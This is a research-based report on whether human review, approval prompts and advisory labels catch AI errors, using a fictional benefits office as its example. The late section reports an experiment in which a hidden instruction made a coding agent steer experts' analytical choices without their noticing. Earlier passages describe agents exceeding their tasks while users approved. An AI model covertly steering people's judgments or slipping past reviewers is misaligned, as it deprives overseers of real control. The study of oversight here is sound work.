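This matters for the benefits office, whose protocol asks caseworkers for a provisional answer before they see the AI's recommendation. The provisional answer gives a caseworker an opinion of her own but doesn't help her decide what to do when the AI disagrees. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that people who judge first still have to make sense of the AI's answer, because its analysis took place separately from theirs.

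Holmberg and colleagues would rather change the form of the advice. An AI could present evidence for and against each option without recommending one, or ask questions that make the person examine her own reasoning. In the cleaner's case, the screen could show the tax record and the payslip side by side and ask which month the claim concerns. The AI could also rule out some options and leave the final choice to the person, as in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026). Holmberg and colleagues offer a conceptual argument but no experiment. A one-sided selection of evidence could also mislead a caseworker as easily as a wrong recommendation.

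The provisional answer is still worth recording. Without the judge-first group's first answers, nobody could have known that the AI's advice was making those participants less accurate. An office that found its caseworkers' final decisions were less accurate than their first ones would have a strong reason to switch the advice off.

### Approval fatigue

A better review screen doesn't help much if the reviewer has stopped reading it. People scrutinize requests less when they must approve many of them, a problem called approval fatigue. It is familiar in programming, where AI agents ask permission to run commands, read files or install software. These actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the code the agent writes, so a developer who checks only the code may never find out.

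Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. So the same person can be careful with code and careless with actions during a single task. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The developers who knew may simply use agents more, but the result gives little support to the idea that knowing the danger makes people careful.

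Most of the developers said agents reduced their workload, yet many found supervising them mentally demanding. They wanted reliability before giving agents more autonomy, and in more than half of their responses they also asked for clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes. A developer who can reverse an action in a second has less need to examine it beforehand.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18 interviews and 115 survey responses that help explain what a click on "approve" may mean. Practitioners looked more or less closely depending on how far they trusted the agent, what could go wrong and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired. A tool that began approving requests automatically after fifty quick approvals could make a permanent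 rule out of one person's fatigue. The survey relies on what developers said about themselves, and the sample was not representative. It also didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show that scrutiny declined as requests accumulated.

Reducing the number of requests does not always help, either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions individually, some left this to an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules stopped fewer of the actions that went beyond the agent's task than individual approval or the automated reviewer did. But people also explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task, so asking them each time was not a reliable safeguard.

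Experienced users seem to stop examining every request and start watching for signs of trouble instead. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. The records don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

### Fifty hours of review

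Suppose the benefits office has 50 hours a month for review. That is enough for three minutes on each of its 1,000 recommendations, or 15 minutes on each of the 200 that look riskiest and none on the rest. Which plan is better depends on how long errors take to find and how well the office can predict which recommendations contain them.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on the time that AI saves, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, then:

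**Chance of finding it within V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)**

Suppose κ is five minutes. A three-minute review then finds 45% of errors and a 15-minute review finds 95%. Fifty of the office's recommendations are wrong, so three minutes on every file would find about 22.6 of them. The selective plan finds 95% of the errors among the 200 riskiest files and none of the others:

| Errors among the 200 riskiest files | Found by selective review | Found by reviewing everything |
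|---|---|---|
| **10 (no better than a random choice)** | 9.5 | 22.6 |
| **20** | 19.0 | 22.6 |
| **24** | 22.8 | 22.6 |
| **30** | 28.5 | 22.6 |
| **40** | 38.0 | 22.6 |

Selective review catches more errors if the riskiest fifth of the files contains at least 24 of the 50 errors, just under half. In general, the share of errors in that fifth must exceed the chance of finding an error in three minutes divided by the chance of finding it in 15. If errors take one minute to find, the ranking must put 95% of them in the top 200 files. If they take 15 minutes, 29% is enough. The harder the errors are to find, the less accurate the ranking has to be, because a short review is unlikely to find them.

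The calculation so far leaves out the sound recommendations that caseworkers wrongly reverse. If they reverse about 1% of the sound recommendations they review, however long they take, then reviewing everything introduces ten new errors and selective review about two. When these are counted, selective review leaves fewer errors in total even if the top 200 contain only 16 of the 50 original errors.

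The office could also choose a plan between these extremes, spending eight minutes on each of the top 200 files and a minute and three quarters on each of the other 800. If the top 200 files contain 24 errors, then by the same formula this plan would find about 27 errors in total, more than either of the original plans. But the formula applies only if caseworkers start searching immediately. If a caseworker needs two minutes to open the file and understand the claim, the short reviews would find nothing.

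The ranking may fail. The simplest one would use the AI's own confidence, which could leave the cleaner's file among the 800 that nobody opens. Signs that don't depend on it, such as two documents that disagree or a recent change of employer, would serve her better. The office would also need to review some low-risk files at random to learn what the ranking misses. Under the criteria in the ICO's draft guidance, the decisions that nobody reviewed would count as solely automated.

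### When an office can stop checking

To leave a group of files unreviewed, the office needs evidence that few of them contain errors. Lijo gives a rule, credited to a 1983 paper, that it takes about 3/*q* clean audits to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *q*. If 1% of recommendations were wrong, the chance of finding no error in 300 randomly chosen files would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Three hundred clean audits are therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Thirty clean audits support only the claim that it is below about 10%.

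The error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile depends on how much loss an error causes. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is about *q*/κ. Finding it avoids the loss from an error that gets through, *c*, but takes time to repair, *R*. Checking therefore stops being worthwhile when *q* falls below κ/(*c* − *R*). In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find (κ), ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The benefits office should include the claimant's losses in *c*, because counting only its own staff's time would raise the threshold and lead it to stop checking too soon.

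On Lijo's figures, even the winning selective plan leaves too many errors in the unchecked files. With 24 errors in the top 200, the other 800 files contain 26, an error rate of 3.25%. That is almost four times the threshold, so the office has a reason to ask for more than 50 hours.

Certifying a group of files as safe also takes a lot of time. The threshold of 0.85% requires 352 audits without an error, which would take 88 hours at 15 minutes each. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, below the threshold, would have only about a 17% chance of passing. The result applies only to the kind of files that the office audited, and to the system as it was then. In the heart-sound trial, the AI's 96% accuracy in validation did not help participants once the AI had begun to fail.

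### Letting the AI or a person decide alone

The strongest evidence for dividing cases comes from an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, described it in an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025). The AI, trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays, was more accurate by itself than about three quarters of the radiologists. Yet the radiologists' average accuracy didn't change when they received its assessments as advice.

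The average combined two opposite effects. The AI's advice made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly that a patient did not have a condition, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

Moehring attributes this to two mistakes. Radiologists moved towards the AI's assessments, but generally gave them too little weight. They also treated these assessments as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia, and the same shadow leads the AI to report a slightly raised probability of it. If she treats the AI's report as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice.

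In another experiment, Moehring and colleagues gave fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, mainly because they overrated their own information.

These findings suggest that the AI could decide the cases in which it is confident, since people add little there or make the result worse. People could handle the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's advice, which seems to mislead them. In the benefits office, the AI might approve straightforward claims by itself, while caseworkers received the difficult files without a recommendation. Holmberg and colleagues similarly accept high automation in low-stakes or urgent work, but would keep people more involved where their engagement matters.

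Moehring doesn't propose this division in the interview. He would train people to reason better about probabilities, or train AI to concentrate on information that people aren't already using. Uncertain advice makes radiologists worse, but that doesn't mean they beat the AI on those cases. The AI might still be more accurate than most of them, even when its prediction is uncertain. A hospital would have to compare the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the two together, separately for confident and uncertain cases.

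Dividing cases by the AI's confidence also depends on the AI being right when it is confident. The mammogram experiment and the heart-sound trial show how badly people can do when a system they trust is wrong, but some of them still overrode it. If the AI decided alone, nobody could override its mistakes. Random audits could reveal that a system has deteriorated, but only after some patients or claimants had received the wrong decision.

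Reviewing only difficult cases may also affect the reviewers. Radiologists who no longer saw ordinary X-rays could lose some of their sense of what normal looks like, the kind of skill loss that critics of required review fear. A caseworker who knew she received only the files the AI couldn't resolve might become more suspicious of honest applicants. And if the AI refused a claim, the claimant would have no caseworker to hold responsible. The office could avoid this by letting the AI approve claims but never refuse them, though staff would then have to review every proposed refusal and the office would end up paying some people who don't qualify.

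## Do advisory labels and warnings change what people do?

An advisory label is the cheapest of the three safeguards, because an office can add a line to the screen in an afternoon. But the line prevents a mistake only if the person who sees it gets through several steps. In the case of the cleaner whose outdated tax record led the AI to recommend refusal, the caseworker has to:

- notice the label;
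- doubt this particular recommendation;
- check it, for example by opening the latest payslip;
- find the error, by seeing that €1,450 is below the limit;
- decide differently and award the benefit.

If she completed each of the five steps 80% of the time, she would correct only about a third of the errors (0.8^5 ≈ 33%). Even fewer corrections would be due to the label, since she would have caught some of the errors without it.

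In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects. They reviewed studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a car or diagnosing a patient, and they distinguish skepticism, verification (attempted and successful) and reliance. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers usually can't tell whether people overlooked it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

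### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw an argument for the diagnosis they had not chosen, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their answer. Students who also saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

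The paper's title overstates its evidence. Kıyak and colleagues wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so a student who changed her mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake, and the trial can't show whether the warning helps people reject wrong advice. The students also gave the AI's advice little weight, which left the warning little reliance to reduce. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 typical in research on advice. The estimate is also imprecise, since the warning's true effect could be anything from halving the odds that a student changed her mind to more than doubling them.

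A disclaimer did better in an experiment with 400 online workers by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer they saw advice from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and could answer again. The researchers made sure that bad advice was as common as good advice. Some participants saw plain advice, and others saw one of three variants:

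- **Disclaimer:** the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.
- **Highlighting:** colour marked the words the model had been least certain of.
- **Implied answer:** the advice argued for an answer without stating it.

These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the participant had at first disagreed with the AI:

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
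|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain advice** | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| **Disclaimer** | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| **Highlighting** | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| **Implied answer** | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implied answers made people follow less of both kinds of advice. Only the disclaimer seemed to make them more discerning. That effect was the one statistically significant result among the paper's 12 comparisons of this ratio, so it may be due to chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and none of the variants significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

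If the disclaimer worked, it probably didn't do so by getting people to check the advice. Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources, and those who saw the disclaimer spent hardly any more time on the advice. They may have trusted their own reasoning more. Blanchard and colleagues seem wrong to describe this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, since the disclaimer changed behaviour on the logic questions and Bo and colleagues did not measure whether anyone noticed it.

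The experiment also took only about ten minutes, and participants saw the disclaimer four times. A caseworker would see it on every file for years. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

Even people who notice a label and believe it may not act differently. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, studied how 1,601 people responded to messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The labels attributed the messages to an AI or a human expert, and Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that most participants believed them. The messages moved participants' views by almost ten percentage points on average,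 and the labels did not change that effect. However, the labels only identified the author, which doesn't determine whether an argument for paying athletes is a good one. Participants therefore had less reason to discount the message than a caseworker has to question an income figure.

Distrusting AI in general does not necessarily make people doubt a particular answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues, who tried to discredit AI as a source before showing people AI-generated misinformation. Participants trusted AI less afterwards, but the false claims influenced them just as much.

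### Expressions of uncertainty

A warning that appears on every answer doesn't help people decide which answers to check. An AI system could instead use uncertain wording for particular answers, and older experiments found that people respond strongly to such wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people answering trivia questions could use a model's answer or look the answer up themselves. They relied on the model 96% of the time when its answer began "I am certain it's" and 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

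Kim, Liao and colleagues tested more realistic answers in 2023 (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half of these answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of uncertainty.

| | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with "I'm not sure, but" | AI with "It's not clear, but" |
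|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave the same answer as the AI** | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| **Answered correctly** | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Expressing the AI's uncertainty in the first person significantly reduced people's agreement with it and raised their accuracy. Impersonal wording had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Even with the first-person wording, people were no more accurate than those who had no AI, so the expressions of uncertainty mostly undid the harm from a very unreliable system.

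Kim and colleagues also asked participants whether they had checked the AI's answers. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the uncertain answers and 23.0% of the others. So the wording prompted some checking, though people without the AI reported searching for 92.9% of questions. These self-reports may overstate how much people checked. Participants said they had read the AI's linked sources for roughly two thirds of its answers but clicked on a link for only about one third, so some may have read only the titles.

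Their accuracy was about the same whether an answer included the first-person phrase (75.7%) or not (73.6%). The phrase may have made people warier of the whole system rather than of particular answers, which would make sense because the researchers attached it at random. In a real office, expressions of uncertainty would be more useful if they appeared mainly on the answers most likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite later work by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in which people judged a model's accuracy better when its explanations reflected its actual confidence.

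Another later experiment suggests that making answers easier to check can reduce over-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues report that in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Microsoft includes first-person expressions of uncertainty in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with the system's actual users.

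### Warnings about particular weaknesses

A label could also identify the kinds of cases the system often gets wrong, as the cautions in *Loomis* were meant to do. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 online workers, who had to classify satellite images or birds, or detect fake hotel reviews. Some worked alone, and some had a simulated AI they believed was 90% accurate. Others had the AI and also saw a note on ten of their 30 items, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate for that type of item.

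Blanchard and colleagues write that these notes improved people's ability to catch errors in all three tasks, but Cabrera and colleagues' own results are weaker. People who saw the notes did significantly better than people without AI in two tasks, but they did not do significantly better overall in any task than people who had the AI without notes. The notes covered six groups of difficult items and significantly improved people's answers, compared with the AI alone, in only one group, two similar kinds of woodpecker. The experiment had only 25 people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

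The hotel reviews show that a person can doubt the AI and still not benefit. The AI was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each review was either truthful or fake, so anyone who saw the note could have been right about four in five by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Yet the note did not significantly improve accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override an AI that was probably wrong. A caseworker would probably find "the tax record is older than the latest payslip, so use the payslip" more helpful than an error rate, because it includes what to do next.

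### When an AI label weakens review

A label can also make people correct fewer mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The page showed which of the five parts were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 in one version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the other, where one was. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or an AI system, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

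| | Fair mark | Average distance from it, "colleague" | Average distance from it, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposed mark too harsh** | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| **Proposed mark too lenient** | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and regions, Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.30 points, or 22%. For the lenient mark, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

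The exercise and mark were the same and only the label differed, so the AI label itself made teachers worse at reviewing the harsh mark. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou describes the experiment as a test of the standard reassurance that "a human will check the AI's work". In the benefits office, the nearest equivalent of a harsh mark is a wrong refusal. If caseworkers react as the teachers did, they would correct fewer wrong refusals that carry an AI label than identical ones from a colleague.

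But the office can't solve this by deleting the label, because caseworkers already know that their recommendations come from software. A notice that the output is from an AI and only advisory therefore has to overcome any deference that this knowledge creates. The experiment compared an AI with a colleague and did not test whether the word "advisory" helps.

The reason for the effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers who considered the AI a competent grader. However, they asked about competence only after the teachers had chosen their marks, and teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. The effect was clearest among younger teachers and those more confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain. Still, these results give an office no reason to assume that its most technically confident staff will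 be its best reviewers.

### Chatbots' own disclaimers

Chatbots attach disclaimers to medical answers much less often than they used to. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, such as X-rays, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

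*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), published in November, audited 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. The researchers worded each case three ways, as if it came from a clinician, a caregiver or the person affected. Many models gave lay users hedged, simplified advice but answered clinicians in the style of a professional consultation. Clinicians may need less simplification, but they may still need a reminder that the answer could be wrong.

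Neither study included legal questions. Flathers and colleagues also sent their questions directly to the models, so their audit did not cover any permanent notice an app displays next to the conversation.

If general disclaimers have little effect, users may not have lost much protection as disclaimers became less common. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* recommends making disclaimers compulsory in medical answers and adapting them to the severity of the case and the type of question. Adapting them seems more promising than making them compulsory, because a disclaimer that appears only when the danger is greater gives the user a reason to check that answer.

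Some people fear that disclaimers make an AI seem candid and therefore more trustworthy. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people, some of whom did interpret disclaimers as signs of honesty. This is weak evidence, because the survey asked people how much they trusted short texts and observed no decisions. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Participants reported an average influence of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts with no disclaimer, which suggests that their answers are a poor measure of what disclaimers do. In the larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person expressions of uncertainty made people less willing to use the system but barely changed how trustworthy they believed it was.

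### Labels that assign responsibility

Defenders of advisory labels can reply that these experiments test the wrong thing, because a label may be meant to establish who decides. It gives a caseworker grounds to object if her manager insists that she follow the software, and an appeal panel can hold the office to its statement that a person made the decision. The label could be useful in both ways even if it never led anyone to check more payslips.

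This is a good reason to keep labels, but not to count them as protection against errors. An office that relies on a label to assign responsibility still needs another way to make sure that caseworkers check the AI's advice. A warning does not reliably protect the organisation either. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from *Moffatt* and the cases of invented citations that courts and tribunals care about how organisations and professionals verify AI output, as well as whether they disclosed that it might be wrong.

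Assigning responsibility might also change behaviour. In the experiment with teachers, those who saw the AI as more responsible for its mark tended to change the harsh mark less. As with competence, the researchers asked about responsibility only afterwards, so this is at most a hint that "you are responsible for this decision" could work better than "AI can make mistakes". None of these experiments tested a label that assigns responsibility, even though it is closest to what many organisations mean by "advisory".

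### A test in the benefits office

A field experiment could settle whether labels change caseworkers' decisions. The office would randomly assign each caseworker to one of four versions of the screen:

- no label;
- a general warning that the AI can make mistakes;
- a statement that the recommendation is advisory and the caseworker is responsible for the decision;
- a specific warning when documents conflict, with an instruction to compare them.

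Each caseworker should keep the same version throughout, because a warning on one file might make her warier of the next, as seems to have happened in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The test should last several months, so that the researchers can compare the first and last weeks to see whether people stop noticing the label. It should include both wrong refusals and wrong awards, because the teachers' reaction to the AI label may have depended on the direction of the error.

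The researchers would measure every step. They could ask caseworkers to recall the label after a few randomly chosen files, and to estimate beforehand how likely the recommendation was to be wrong. They should ask rarely, since the questions could make people more careful. The software would record whether a caseworker opened the payslip and which income she entered. An audit would measure the catch rate and the false override rate.

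Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70% would take about 350 wrong recommendations for each of the four versions, or 1,400 in total. An office with 50 wrong recommendations a month would need more than two years to collect that many. Ten similar offices could do it in about three months, though the more alike each caseworker's decisions are, the more cases the experiment would need.

The intermediate measurements would show what to change if a label failed. If caseworkers couldn't recall the label, the office could redesign it or show it less often. If they remembered it but didn't open the payslip, they might lack time or think checking was pointless. If they opened the payslip but still confirmed the refusal, better wording would probably not help, and the office should look at their training and whether they feel free to overrule the system.

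## Do required reviewers catch the AI's errors?

Advisory labels seem to do little on their own, so most of the protection has to come from required reviewers. Reviewers can catch errors only in the files they look at, and some skip a large share of theirs.

### Whether the review takes place

Most organisations that use AI say they check its outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research on AI adopters in which 84% said they checked outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight.

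The ICO's work on recruitment suggests that employers can give such answers sincerely and still be wrong. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers thought their software supported decisions instead of making them. They required hiring managers to look at candidates' suitability scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select by hand who would advance. But the employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers with many applications from depending on the scores. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

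In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool gives each candidate a red, amber or green score and lets the manager read the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, even though the manager rejects the candidates himself. A green candidate in the same recruitment round may get a proper human decision. The ICO does count it as meaningful involvement when a recruiter goes through all the scores and answers, considers other material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate.

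A manager like the one in the case study could be an excellent judge of the applications he reads and still miss most of the tool's errors. Suppose the tool wrongly gives a green score to ten unsuitable candidates and a red score to 12 suitable ones, and he catches eight of the first group but none of the second. He has caught 80% of the errors among green candidates but only 36% of all the errors (8 of 22). He may notice that a green candidate is unsuitable at the interview, but he is unlikely to discover the errors among red candidates because they are never interviewed.

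Reading everything would use up much of the time that the software saves. At six minutes each, 200 applications take 20 hours. The alternative is to treat the decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

The ICO did not check whether the managers' rejections were right, so its findings can't be used to calculate the share of errors the managers caught. Researchers need to know which outputs are wrong to measure that, and the easiest way is to plant the errors themselves.

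### Planted errors in medical work

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 20 practising physicians handled a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of these errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of them sent the faulty draft unedited.

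A catch rate of about a third is well below the 60% in the invented benefits office. At that rate, 1,000 reviews a month would reduce the office's wrong decisions only from 50 to about 43. The estimate is rough because it comes from 20 people and four errors, but the true rate would have to be much higher for review to look dependable.

Some of the planted errors were false statements, and others were omissions of something the patient needed to know. The physicians caught both kinds at roughly the same rate (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*), although one might expect omissions to be much harder to catch because nothing on the page is wrong.

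Fox and colleagues studied AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to sign. In a companion audit of 565 notes from three commercial products, 31.3% had at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures concerned allergies and medication. Two of the three products recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. A doctor who reads such a note ought to notice the error, since she knows she examined nobody, but she can catch a missing allergy only if she remembers what the patient said.

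If a hospital doubts that its doctors review notes attentively, it might use a second AI model to check them. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for such a checker by comparing its scores for a flawed note and for the same note without the flaw. Guessing would score the flawed note lower 50% of the time. The designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. They did better when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of notes. A checklist of facts might help doctors too, because checking whether a note includes the penicillin allergy is easier than checking whether anything is missing, but Fox and colleagues tested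 the method only on models.

Doctors also miss wrong advice about diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included evaluating its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with a language model's recommendations available. One group received only sound recommendations, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and the second averaged 73.3%.

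That 11.6-point gap is an average over cases with good and bad advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the second group scored about 23 points lower on the other three. Its score on those cases would still be above 60%, so many physicians must have resisted the wrong advice or partly corrected it. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing the help of right advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice. The trial shows that 20 hours of training were not enough, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show that the training was useless.

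### When the AI's choice is defensible

Each decision in the medical tests could be marked against a right answer, but much professional work has no such answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied whether experts who work with an AI agent still make the judgement calls themselves.

The study's participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates a programme's effects. They analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Each participant worked with Claude Code for about an hour to estimate the service's effect on productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted an improvement of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on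 the study.

The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists from Anthropic's account:

- **Outcome:** crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost.
- **Comparison:** compare farms' levels of productivity after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much productivity changed over time.
- **Farms:** estimate the effect for the full membership, or only for the farms that had enrolled.
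- **Weighting:** count each farm equally, or in proportion to its production.

A coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. An instruction hidden from the participants told the agent to make the best honest case for that option without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants suspected that the agent had such an instruction.

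On the four analytical choices, participants took the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, since a coin had picked the side. Put another way, an option was 72 percentage points more likely to win when the agent argued for it than when it argued against it (86 − 14). The table gives this estimate and the other three that the researchers had registered:

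| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference |
|---|---|
| **Choosing an option on the four analytical choices** | +72 points |
| **Abandoning a side already taken** | +53 points |
| **Making a particular final recommendation** | +17 points, could be chance |
| **Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate** | +23 points, could be chance |

The second row matters most for review because it covers people who had their own opinion. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade article with a detailed account of the results, reports that these people switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. But in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

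The weaker effect on the final recommendation is less reassuring than it looks, because an analyst's choice of measure can determine the recommendation without any further persuasion. Suppose the advisory service raises yield per hectare by 5% but also raises costs, so that yield per unit of cost rises by only 1%. The service will pass the board's threshold if the analyst measures yield per hectare, but fail if the analyst measures yield per unit of cost. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

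When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of its influence, since people defending a statistical method normally give reasons for the method, wherever they first heard them, and participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along, and an outside reader could hardly have told from the justifications.

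The study has several limits. The hidden instruction made the agent more one-sided than usual. All participants did a single task with synthetic data in a field new to them, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Most importantly, no option was wrong, so participants who followed the agent were not over-relying on it in the sense of accepting an error. IT之家 also reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A client worried mainly about faulty calculations would have been better off with the assisted analysts.

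But a model favors some options even when nobody instructs it to. Without the hidden instruction, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If many teams use the same model, their conclusions may agree because the model favored the same options each time, and readers may mistake this for independent confirmation. As KIberblick remarks, reviewers who only look for mistakes won't find this kind of influence. For example, the rules might let the benefits office assess irregular earnings by either the latest month or a three-month average. If the AI always proposes the average, caseworkers will probably confirm it, and applicants whose income has just fallen will lose money even though nobody made an error.

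Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the findings as a challenge to the usual assumption that experts who delegate work still make the decisions that matter. The management scholar Nicolai Foss discussed the study in an essay of 7 November, which starts from the common view that a human in the loop is a safeguard. Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, cites that essay and adds an example from a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot. Users had checked that the sources behind an answer existed but not when they were last updated, and none had been updated in 2026. A caseworker makes the same mistake by confirming that the cleaner's tax record shows €2,300 without checking whether the record is current.

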